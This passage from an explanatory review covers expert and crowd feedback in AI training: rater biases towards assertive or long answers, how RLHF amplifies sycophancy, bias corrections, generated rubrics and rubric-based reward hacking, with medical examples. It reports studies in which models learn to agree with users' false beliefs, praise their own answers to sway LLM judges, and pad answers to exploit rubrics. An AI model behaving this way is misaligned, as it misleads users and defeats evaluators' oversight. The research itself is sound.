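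Modelling each expert separately worked better in that study. On five of six dimensions, judges given up to nine of an expert's own scores were better at identifying the proposals that expert rated above average than judges given other experts' scores. But using nine examples for each of six dimensions requires 54 scores from every new expert. In Lin and colleagues' study, editing the model with a single example raised average accuracy by 2.5 to 8 points, depending on which example was used.

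A personal model copies an expert's mistakes along with their expertise, and the expert's past record isn't always enough to build such a model. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) found that LLM judges given a user's raw history were unreliable on some writing tasks, and proposed learning a rubric for each user instead.

A designer can also keep several standards, such as separate scores from technical and business experts, and show users where they conflict. This preserves the disagreement but makes training harder, because a training objective normally needs one number for each answer. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a way to avoid forcing a compromise, designed for LLM judges. It measures disagreement as

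d = (highest rating − lowest rating) / (number of levels − 1)

On a five-level scale, ratings of 1 and 5 give d = 1, and ratings of 2 and 3 give d = 0.25. If d exceeds a set limit, the answer receives the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. This could be a serious drawback for business proposals, because the most original ideas may also be the most divisive, and the model would learn nothing from them.

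The best choice may differ between dimensions. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports that rubrics based on domain knowledge increased agreement between LLM judges in fields with established standards and reduced it in subjective ones. But a dimension's name is a poor guide to whether experts share a standard. For technical validity, which sounds objective, α was −0.03 among the natural-language experts and −0.28 among the materials chemists.

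A small trial, with several experts scoring the same proposals twice a few weeks apart, would be a better guide to whether to average the experts' scores. If the experts disagree with one another no more than with their own earlier scores, the disagreement is probably noise and averaging is reasonable. If each expert is consistent but they differ from one another, averaging would hide a real difference in standards.

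## How raters' biases reach a trained model

Averaging raters' judgments doesn't remove a bias that most of them share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how the reward model learns such a bias from the votes and the language model then shifts towards the answers that benefit from it. Earlier sections described possible examples. Elhassan and colleagues found that surface features explained slightly more of clinicians' votes than safety ratings did. People also preferred a cheerful financial adviser whose users picked less suitable stocks. Researchers have to vary style deliberately to learn whether style itself changes judgments.

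### Assertive answers and unnoticed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave five language models a hidden instruction about style before each request to summarise a news article, describe a product or explain how to do something. One version of the instruction was to answer authoritatively, as if the model knew the topic well, and another was to be cautious and uncertain. Two more were to use simple or complex language.

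One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the 1,500 answers, a second scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. An instruction about style might also change how many errors an answer actually contains, so the researchers themselves checked 300 answers for each type of error.

Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers and narrower for cautious ones. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers, which were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Complex language had no clear effect on how many factual errors crowdworkers reported. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, though this could partly be because better answers sound more assertive.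 The researchers knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their own error counts are not strictly unbiased.

Asking raters to score each criterion separately doesn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different request. Such an answer should be no less factual than any other, but crowdworkers marked it as containing more factual errors. Their poor overall impression of the answer seems to have influenced their ratings on individual criteria. The same may have happened with clinicians' ratings on MOOVE.

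The evidence about trained models was much weaker. At equal quality scores, Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. The researchers called this evidence preliminary. The two models differ in size, data and developer, and Command had also learned from preference scores. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

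Training on preferences doesn't always make a model more confident. In a newer experiment, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*) trained a small Llama model to score higher on a preference-based reward model, and its average stated confidence stayed the same. However, the model had already been tuned to follow instructions, and stated confidence isn't quite the same as an assertive tone.

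### Are experts harder to sway?

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) extends the earlier finding to a model's explanations of its reasoning. A confident tone reduced participants' log-odds of noticing an error by 0.49. If they caught half the errors in neutral explanations, they would catch about 38% in confident ones. The effect was largest for omissions, the most common kind of severe error in the study of AI medical advice described earlier. But tone did not change how much participants agreed with the explanation or trusted it, so people can miss more errors in a confident answer without liking it more.

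The experiments with doctors are less direct. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave these patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, whatever their attitude to AI. Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* were harder to influence. They kept their own answer 85.6% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, but switched only 10% of the time when the AI was right and they were wrong. They seem to have resisted AI advice in general, so the 85.6% figure doesn't necessarily mean they were good at spotting its errors.

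Both experiments measured whether doctors followed advice, not how they scored written answers. A closer test would ask physicians to rate answers that give the same medical content in confident or cautious wording, with errors planted in some of them.

The evidence on whether raters prefer longer answers is mixed. In a comparison of medical models in *CLR-voyance* (2026), raters chose the longer answer in 98.7% of 158 clear verdicts on spine cases. On obesity cases, they did so 98.4% of the time for one pair of models but only 37% of the time for another. The comparison did not control answer length, and the paper notes that its own model's longer answers also listed more clinical content. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who revised a language model's draft replies to patients deleted text more often than they added it (39 answers versus 14).

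Replacing people with LLM judges doesn't remove the association with length. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared answers to the same medical question and found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after controlling for which model wrote it. Here too, some of the longer answers may have been better.

### What the reward model learns

A reward model can acquire a bias that its raters don't have. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the training data for several widely used reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

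The team then had a language model write new pairs that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On the jargon pairs, reward models disagreed with the majority of three human raters more than half the time. Across the five features, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's. Perhaps jargon in the original data often came with expertise that raters valued, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself.

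### How training enlarges a small preference

Suppose a reward model scores confident wording 0.2 points higher than cautious wording. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means raters choose the confident one of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time.

Reinforcement learning then raises this reward, subject to the penalty for moving away from the starting model (its strength was τ in the first section, but most papers call it β). The best possible policy, meaning the best set of probabilities for the model's answers, is

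new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

With β = 0.1, the odds of confident wording become

new odds = starting odds × exp(0.2 / 0.1) = starting odds × e² ≈ starting odds × 7.4

A model that used confident wording half the time would therefore end up using it 88% of the time. The table shows the result for other penalties and starting points.

| Penalty β | Odds multiplied by | Starting from 5% confident | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
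|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 6% | 23% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 13% | 40% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 28% | 65% | 88% |
| 0.05 | 54.6 | 74% | 93% | 98% |

The increase occurs because training reinforces high-reward answers rather than matching how often raters chose each kind. With a weak penalty, even a small reward advantage leads the model to give the favored kind of answer almost every time.

The same process also amplifies good preferences. If a correct dose earns 1 point and a confident tone earns 0.2, a cautious answer with the correct dose scores 0.8 points more than a confident answer with the wrong one, and training will strongly favour it. The bias does most harm when the reward model can't distinguish correct doses from wrong ones, because tone then determines which answer scores higher.

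The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Training reaches the best possible policy. In practice, limits on computing power and on the model itself mean that it only approximates this.
- The starting model already produces both kinds of answer. If it never uses confident wording, reweighting its answers can't introduce any.
- Confident wording earns exactly 0.2 on every question, and confident and cautious answers are otherwise equally good.
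- The reward's scale is fixed. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, although the reward model still ranks all answers in the same order.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, drop the third assumption. They study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their result applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks. The odds of the feature grow by this factor:

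average of exp(reward / β) among answers with the feature / the same average among answers without it

The average reward alone can therefore be misleading. Suppose every cautious answer scores 0, while 90% of confident answers score −0.1 and the other 10% score 0.4. Confident answers are worse on average, at −0.05. With β = 1, training makes them slightly rarer. With β = 0.1, it multiplies their odds by about 5.8, because the few high-scoring ones become much more common.

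Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour sycophancy, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The answers that agreed with the user received a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions.

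A reward model then picked the best of several new answers. Increasing the number of answers, which optimises more strongly for the reward, made the chosen answers more sycophantic and less truthful on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and had the opposite effect on the others.

The team also suspects that rewards become more sycophantic when the people who write the questions also judge the answers, since they may believe any mistakes their questions contain. Clinicians on MedArena do both. The team did not test this idea, but others could by having a second clinician judge the same answers.

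### Removing a bias from the reward

The simplest correction is to add a control. A developer estimates how fast the reward rises with length and subtracts that amount:

corrected reward = reward − g × length

Here g is the estimated reward per unit of length. This assumes that length has the same effect everywhere and that the whole effect is bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) relaxes part of the first assumption by fitting a curve instead of a straight line.

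A correction can reduce the overall correlation between length and reward without removing the length bias. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that also fits a curve to length, using five reward models. Across all answers to AlpacaEval's general instructions, the average strength of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same question, however, the four strongest reward models now scored shorter answers higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original association with length. On school mathematics problems, all five now scored longer answers higher. When one of the corrected models was used to select the best of several solutions, accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

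Pooling the questions hid these problems because some questions need longer answers than others. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), one model's correlation between length and reward even rose from 0.369 to 0.441 after a correction.

Another approach is to balance the training pairs so that style and quality vary independently. To separate confidence from accuracy, for example, a dataset needs both confident and cautious answers, with some right and some wrong in each group. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes a method of this kind called Crome, which creates altered answers to teach a reward model to tell real improvements from changes in style.

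Bharadwaj and colleagues used a simpler version, adding training pairs in which the padded, flattering or otherwise altered answer always lost. After this training, reward models' choices differed from people's on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often reward models and people chose the altered answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Their RewardBench scores hardly changed.

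This works only if the alteration changes nothing that matters, which isn't true of one of the team's own examples. The short answer says that regular exercise strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer one is wordy, but it also mentions jogging and cycling and suggests at least 30 minutes a day. A reward model that learns to reject the longer answer may also learn to reject practical advice.

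Developers can reverse votes, as Movva and colleagues did in Arena, or train the reward model to ignore a named feature. ODIN splits the reward into a length part and a quality part, then discards the length part before training the language model. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a term to the reward model's training that discourages reliance on such features, and reports better results than with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. Both approaches assume that the feature can be separated from quality, which is difficult if thorough answers are nearly always long.

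### When an answer deserved its length or confidence

Correcting for length can remove reward for real quality. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for each useful warning and 0.2 points for every 50 words, regardless of content. In its training data, half of the extra 50-word passages contain a useful warning and half are padding, so an extra passage raises the reward by 0.7 points on average.

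A developer who treats this whole increase as bias will subtract 0.7 for every 50 words, although only 0.2 of that is bias. The net value of a 50-word warning then drops from 1.2 to 0.5, and the net value of a 100-word warning drops to zero (1 + 0.4 − 1.4). If an expert had marked the useful warnings, a regression on both warnings and length could have recovered the correct figure of 0.2.

Lamparth and colleagues saw real losses when they subtracted a length penalty from the reward during training:

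| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens, which are words or parts of words) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test and answer length would have thought the correction harmless. The team calls the result "bias substitution" because training shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. The penalty may have encouraged the model to drop expressions of doubt because they add words. Shorter answers may also have lost useful reasoning, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

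Confident wording is sometimes justified. An answer about anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction, should be firm that the patient needs adrenaline at once. A reward that penalised all confident wording would encourage the model to hedge. Penalising confidence only when the answer is wrong or the evidence is weak would be better, but someone would have to check the answers.

Shapira and colleagues propose a selective correction of this kind for sycophancy. They subtract a penalty from an answer's score only when the answer agrees with a user's false belief. For each question, the penalty is the smallest that stops training from making agreement more common. If agreement always earns an extra 0.2 points, the penalty is 0.2. The correction doesn't remove the starting model's sycophancy, and it needs a reliable way to detect both agreement and false beliefs. The team derived the penalty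 mathematically but did not train a model with it.

A developer can't confirm that a bias correction worked by testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a correction that succeeds, one that replaces the bias with another, and one that overcorrects can all produce identical results on such a set, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or pick answers, then measuring the accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias without causing another.

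### Knee pain that the experts' scale missed

All the corrections above start from a feature that someone has identified, so they can't add a criterion that the experts' standard leaves out. In a 2021 Nature Medicine paper, Pierson and colleagues found evidence of such an omission in the grading of knee X-rays.

Radiologists grade osteoarthritis, the wearing down of a joint, on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Black patients in the study reported considerably more knee pain than other patients with the same X-ray grade. The additional pain could have come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something in the knee that the scale didn't measure.

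To test the second explanation, the team trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from the X-ray alone. They used 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients for training and tested the model on 1,295 other patients. They then measured how much each gap in pain shrank when they compared patients with the same radiologists' grade, or with the same prediction from the model:

| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Share accounted for by radiologists' grade | Share accounted for by the model |
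|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 points | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 points | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 points | 8% | 30% |

For the racial gap, the 95% intervals were 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the model.

Researchers developed the scale decades ago in white British populations, so it may miss causes of pain that are more common in other groups. A radiologist can apply such a scale perfectly and still give no weight to a painful change that isn't on it. A model trained on those grades would learn the same omission.

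Training on patients' reports instead of experts' grades helped, but the result also depended on which patients supplied the reports. When the team left all Black patients out of the training data, the model accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. With diverse training sets of the same size, it accounted for 4.9 times as much on average.

Patients are the best source of information about their own pain, and the results show that X-rays contain information about pain that the grade misses. The model also predicted pain better than the grade did within racial groups, so it was not simply recognising a patient's race. But the team could not identify which features of the knee it used. Its predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain (the grade explained 10%) and left more than half of the racial gap unexplained. The rest of the gap could come from knee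 problems the model didn't detect, causes outside the knee, or differences in how people use a pain scale.

Reported pain also can't show which treatment would work. The team calculated that using the model instead of the grade to judge severity would raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%. But the study did not measure pain after surgery, which determines whether those patients would benefit.

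## Turning preference pairs into rubrics that train a model

Inverse Constitutional AI produces lists of principles that apply to a whole dataset. A rubric can cover a single question, so that a question about a feverish infant gets different criteria from one about a drug interaction. Experts can write such rubrics, but rarely for the thousands of questions that training needs. Several teams have therefore had language models write them from pairs of answers, given which answer in each pair was preferred.

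### From one choice to a rubric

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, call their method contrastive rubric generation. They give a language model a question, the preferred answer and the rejected one, with instructions to do three things:

1. List the explicit requirements in the question, such as a word limit. These become hard rules.
2. Find the specific ways in which the preferred answer is better.
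3. Restate each of these as a general principle, leaving out names, numbers and facts from the answers.

The third step keeps the rubric from just describing the winning answer, but it also discards expert knowledge. Suppose a physician preferred an answer because it gave the right dose of paracetamol for a child. The rubric can require accurate dosing but can't include the dose, so whoever applies it must already know the dose. FinAutoRubric instead put the correct value in the rubric.

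Each rubric then has to pass a consistency filter. A language model reads the rubric and two answers without being told which one won, and picks the better one. For each question,

rubric accuracy = (pairs where the model picks the preferred answer) / (all pairs of answers to that question)

Liu and colleagues drop rubrics with an accuracy below 0.5, then drop every remaining pair the model got wrong. If a question has only one pair, they keep its rubric only if the model picks the recorded winner.

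This filter is good at removing rubrics that mislead the judge, but it lets useless ones through. If the judge would pick the winner 70% of the time without a rubric, about 70% of the rubrics that have no effect on it will pass. Four ranked answers make six pairs, and a judge that guessed on each pair would get at least three right about 66% of the time.

The filter also tests the rubric as a whole, so a criterion can pass without contributing anything. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, removed one to three criteria at random from each rubric in existing data and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy, originally 95.65%, changed by at most 0.42 points. Some criteria probably overlap, so the remaining ones still measure what the removed ones did. In their own method, the model first identifies the passage in each answer that supports its assessment, then writes a short rubric.

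In much of the OpenRubrics data, no person chose the preferred answer. For the medical questions, open models wrote the answers and two existing reward models ranked them, with no clinician involved. A rubric that agrees with those rankings reproduces the reward models' preferences, including any bias towards length.

### Using the rubrics as a reward model

Liu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on the rubrics that passed. One copy learned to write a rubric from the question alone, and the other to compare two answers using that rubric. Together they form a reward model called Rubric-RM.

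In one test, a user asked for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. Rubric-RM wrote three hard rules, including the paragraph limit, and five principles, such as using original expressions and avoiding unnecessary elaboration. It rejected the longer answer for breaking the limit, while two other reward models preferred it.

The prompt for general questions instructs the judge to check the most important objective criterion first, such as a length limit. This works well for instructions about form. In medicine, the same order could be dangerous, because an answer with the wrong dose might win by keeping to a word limit.

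Across ten tests, Rubric-RM averaged 70.1, compared with 61.7 for the best other reward model of similar size and 57.7 for the untrained Qwen model writing and applying its own rubrics. Its 8.4-point lead over the other reward model averaged 13.0 points on the five tests of instruction following and 3.7 points on the other five. The hard rules may account for much of this difference, and they come from the question, so no one had to infer them from a preference.

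A version trained on scientific and medical data scored 68.3 on comparisons from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The best competing model of similar size scored 66.9. When Liu and colleagues used their version to train a small chatbot, the chatbot's HealthBench score rose from 21.6 to 23.8, while training with the competing model raised it to 22.7. These gains are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them.

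### Training the rubric writer and the judge in turn

Rubric-RM learns by imitating finished rubrics, so training never rewards it for writing one that works better. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, add that reward in a system called Rubric-ARM. The writer produces a rubric from the question, and the judge uses it to compare the answers. Both models then receive

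reward = 1 if the judge's verdict matches the recorded choice, and 0 otherwise

The objective is to maximise the average of this reward over all pairs. If both models changed at once, a wrong verdict would not show whether the rubric or the judge was at fault, so Xu and colleagues train them in turn:

1. The writer stays fixed and supplies one rubric per pair. The judge practises on these rubrics and earns an extra reward for addressing every criterion.
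2. The judge stays fixed. The writer produces six rubrics per question, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

After starting from imitation, as Rubric-RM does, the system goes through this cycle three times. The size of each adjustment depends on how a rubric compares with the others for the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group

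If four of the six rubrics lead to the recorded choice, those four each get an advantage of about +0.7 and the other two each get about −1.4. If all six succeed, that question provides no training signal for the writer.

The last row of the table shows results for the two larger models that produced Rubric-RM's training data, with GPT-4.1 Mini as the writer and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge. In this comparison, they did not see which answer had won.

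| System | All ten tests | Five tests of following instructions | Other five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best other reward model of similar size | 61.7 | 51.7 | 71.7 |
| Untrained Qwen3 8B with its own rubrics | 57.7 | 54.0 | 61.4 |
| Rubric-RM | 70.1 | 64.7 | 75.4 |
| Rubric-ARM | 74.8 | 70.1 | 79.5 |
| Larger models with their own rubrics | 71.3 | 67.0 | 75.5 |

Rubric-ARM scores 4.7 points higher than Rubric-RM. It also does better on creative writing preferences (63.2 against 60.3), a subject missing from its training data. But both the rubric writer and the judge received extra training, so we can't attribute the whole gain to better rubrics. Testing Rubric-ARM's judge with Rubric-RM's rubrics would separate the effect of the rubrics from that of the judge's training.

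Training the writer before the judge lowered the average to 72.4, and leaving out the extra reward for addressing every criterion lowered it to 72.6. More than 70% of each drop came from one test of precise instructions, so these two design choices may matter less on other tests.

Training a chatbot with Rubric-ARM as the reward raised the average of its instruction-following and general-preference scores from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when training used an existing reward model.

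### Adding criteria while the model trains

A rubric written before training can't cover every habit that training will encourage. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, mention chatbots that learn to praise their own answers. Claiming that the advice that follows is the most relevant often leads the LLM judge to rate it as relevant.

Their method begins with rubrics written by people and adds criteria as training goes on. One of their examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric that gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. A round of training goes like this:

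1. The model being trained writes several answers, and a comparison model writes others. The comparison model is either the starting model or the model from the previous step.
2. Another language model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs made of one answer from each. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and for signs that an answer is exploiting the rubric.
3. It turns these differences into new criteria, each with a positive weight, and a second prompt merges duplicates. About eight new criteria usually remain.
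4. GPT-4.1 Mini checks the trained model's answers against the old and new criteria. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the positive points available.
5. Training makes answers with above-average scores more likely, using the same advantage formula as Rubric-ARM.

Suppose two answers both mention limewater, but one adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. Both score 9/9 under the original rubric, so training can't favour either. If the round adds a criterion worth 3 points for leaving out irrelevant detail, the answer without the remark scores 12/12 and the other scores 9/12.

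Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, some written in the rubric and some missing. The error in a training step then has an upper limit:

error ≤ (a factor that depends on the model) × (total weight of the missing criteria)

Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit, assuming the criterion belongs to the true reward. If it doesn't, the same calculation adds the criterion's weight to the limit.

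Rezaei and colleagues trained a small Qwen model separately on general questions and on expert questions in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. The general rubrics had about 10 criteria each, and the expert rubrics had 18. The last column shows the version that uses the previous step for comparison.

| Test | Before training | Human-written rubrics | With added criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
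| General: AlpacaEval win rate | 30.0 | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| General: the same, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.0 | 30.4 |
| General: Arena-Hard win rate | 50.0 | 52.4 | 56.5 |
| Expert: new questions scored with human rubrics | 33.6 | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| Expert: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 34.7 | 36.2 | 38.1 |
| Expert: GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.2 | 79.9 | 80.5 |

The reported improvement of up to 8 points over human-written rubrics comes from AlpacaEval, and it shrinks to 2.4 points after adjustment for answer length. The human-written rubrics alone had raised the unadjusted win rate by 16 points but did not raise the length-adjusted rate, so longer answers may explain much of both gains.

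The gains in expert fields were smaller. GPQA-Diamond and GSM8K have answer keys, so they provide a more independent check than an LLM judge. The 1.9-point gain on GPQA-Diamond is about four of its 198 questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### When the recorded choice is biased

All three methods can encode a bias. OpenRubrics keeps rubrics that reproduce the recorded choice, and Rubric-ARM rewards them. If a bias influenced that choice, a rubric that encodes the bias will reproduce the choice more often than one that doesn't.

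Suppose clinicians compare 100 pairs of answers and always choose the longer one, which has the correct dose in 80 pairs and the wrong dose in the other 20. A rubric for correct dose matches 80 of their votes, while a rubric for thorough coverage matches all 100 if the judge treats length as thoroughness. The consistency filter would remove the dose rubric from exactly the 20 pairs where it would have favored the correct dose over the clinicians' choice. Under Rubric-ARM's objective, the dose rubric would receive an average reward of 0.80 and the thoroughness rubric 1.00.

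The surviving rubric would also look reasonable, since few people would object to a criterion asking for thorough coverage, although the clinicians in this example were responding only to length. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that rubrics may still reflect biases in the models and datasets behind them. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) applies a similar check to generated images and calls it a "weak safeguard" against the model's own biases.

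The filter can also distort the data in the opposite direction. If the judge can identify the right dose, it may reject the answer with the wrong one whatever the rubric contains. The filter will then drop the expert's mistaken vote, which would improve the data. But the judge may also reject an expert's choice because it lacks the expert's knowledge, such as why doctors rarely prescribe a drug in a particular situation. The filter would drop that vote too, even though such knowledge is what makes experts worth consulting.

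No person compares the answers in the online method, so there are no human choices to reproduce. Human judgment enters only through the original rubric, and o3-mini decides which differences deserve points. In the limewater example, Rezaei and colleagues present the claim that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide as a desirable detail that the original rubric fails to reward. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion that rewarded this claim would teach the model a mistake.

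### How closely do generated rubrics match experts' rubrics?

In *RubricRAG* (2026), language models wrote rubrics for HealthBench questions without seeing examples. Their rubrics shared little wording with the physicians' rubrics, and an LLM judge rated them only moderately similar in meaning. Giving the models rubrics for similar questions brought the wording closer but did not improve the similarity in meaning as much.

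*Rubricon* (2026) improves rubrics by revising them repeatedly. Its average correlation with human rubrics across four benchmarks was 0.428, the highest of the methods it compared. Two models trained specifically to write rubrics did substantially worse.

These differences affect verdicts. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study of 1,147 difficult pairs in which replacing generated rubrics with human ones raised judges' accuracy by 27% on average. In another study it cites, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a judging test from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%.

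Rezaei and colleagues compared human-written rubrics with rubrics generated by o3-mini as training rewards. On general questions, the human-written rubrics led to an AlpacaEval win rate of 46.4%, against 39.5% for o3-mini's. On GPQA-Diamond, o3-mini's rubrics did just as well (36.6% against 36.2%). A generated rubric can therefore be a usable reward without closely resembling an expert's.

### Higher scores for worse answers

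Even a rubric that matches experts' standards may fail once a model trains on it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two causes. In one, the judge wrongly gives credit for criteria that stronger judges say are unmet, for example when an answer praises itself. In the other, the judge applies the rubric correctly but the rubric leaves something out. An answer may then mention every listed warning and still be inaccurate or full of irrelevant material.

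A better judge helps with the first cause but not enough with the second. In that study, strong LLM judges preferred the trained model when they used the rubric, but judges of the same class preferred the model from before training when they compared the answers without the rubric.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the clearest medical example. It trained a model on rubrics for clinical consultation, which raised the model's rubric score and made its answers four times as long. When LLM judges compared answers without a rubric, one preferred the original model's answers in about two thirds of pairs, and another, from a different developer, preferred them in nearly all. LLM judges tend to favour longer answers, so their preference for the shorter ones is stronger evidence that the training made the answers worse. However, clinicians did not compare the answers.

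The damage was limited to some domains. Both judges preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, but they disagreed in science. The paper attributes the damage to adding up points. If a rubric mostly rewards coverage, a response can gain points by adding another paragraph and seldom loses any.

Researchers have proposed fixes at different stages:

- Before training, *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them.
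- During training, *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the model's errors to revise and reweight the criteria, while preserving what the original rubric was meant to require.
- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the model can't adapt to one fixed list.

Dropping criteria from an incomplete rubric can't add the missing ones. *Rubric Dropout* measures exploitation by having a stronger judge grade the same answers, then calculating the share of criteria that only the training judge credited. If the training judge credits 8 of 10 criteria and the stronger judge rejects 2 of those 8, the share is 0.2. An answer that exploits a gap in the rubric could still score 0, because both judges would correctly credit every listed criterion. Comparisons made without a rubric, preferably by experts, are a better test for such gaps.

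### Where the raters' preferences end

A generated rubric mixes the question's explicit requirements, the reasons behind someone's choice, and criteria the generating model adds on its own. In the online method, we can at least count the points from each source. One example asks for a plan to make a chemical from glyoxal. The expert's rubric has 51 positive points, and the comparisons with the starting model add 13 criteria worth another 43, so the language model's criteria account for 46% of the positive points. One of them repeats the expert's requirement to start from glyoxal, nearly doubling that requirement's weight.

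The sources of improvement are harder to separate in OpenRubrics. Rubric-RM scored 12.4 points higher than the untrained Qwen model, and Liu and colleagues credit the filter and the contrast between answers. But the larger models that produced its training data scored 71.3 without seeing any recorded choices, slightly higher than Rubric-RM's 70.1. Rubric-RM may therefore have learned mostly from these models' general skill at writing and applying rubrics. Rubric-ARM's 74.8 is better evidence that the recorded choices add something, because it exceeds the larger models' score.

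An ablation experiment, which removes one ingredient at a time, could measure this directly. The same language model would write rubrics under each condition below, and the same judge would use those rubrics to predict experts' choices between new answers to the same questions.

| What the rubric writer sees | What a gain over the previous row measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the judge works without a rubric) | – |
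| The question | The question's requirements and the writer's own views |
| The question and two answers | What the answers suggest to the writer |
| The question, two answers and the expert's choice | What the expert's choice adds |

The team would have to leave out the consistency filter at first, because it uses the expert's choice and would make the last comparison harder to interpret. They could then add the filter as a further condition. They could also mark the answer the expert rejected as the winner. If the rubrics barely changed, they would reflect the rubric writer's own preference rather than the expert's.

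If the rubrics in the last two rows led to different verdicts on 15% of pairs, the experiment would need about 1,300 new expert choices, nearly as many as MedArena's total, for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference in accuracy.

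## Building a medical reward from physicians' criteria

The methods in the last section generated rubrics from pairs of answers. Medical teams have also built rewards from criteria based on reference answers, physicians' instructions, or agreement among language models, rather than on choices between answers. Each team then has to combine its criteria into one number, and how it does so can change which answer scores highest.

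### Rubrics written from reference answers

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions. They gave it each question with a reference answer and asked it to list what a good answer should contain. The reference answer is an imperfect substitute for an expert, because some reference answers come from experts and others from strong language models.

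GPT-4o labelled each item essential, important, optional or pitfall (a mistake to avoid), and the team gave each label a fixed weight. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. A formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction. The reference answer is to give only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting too fast can cause harm.

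| Item in the rubric | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full correction | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why only a partial correction comes first | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit, a measure of the acidosis | Optional | 0.3 |
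| Risk of correcting too fast | Pitfall | 0.9 |

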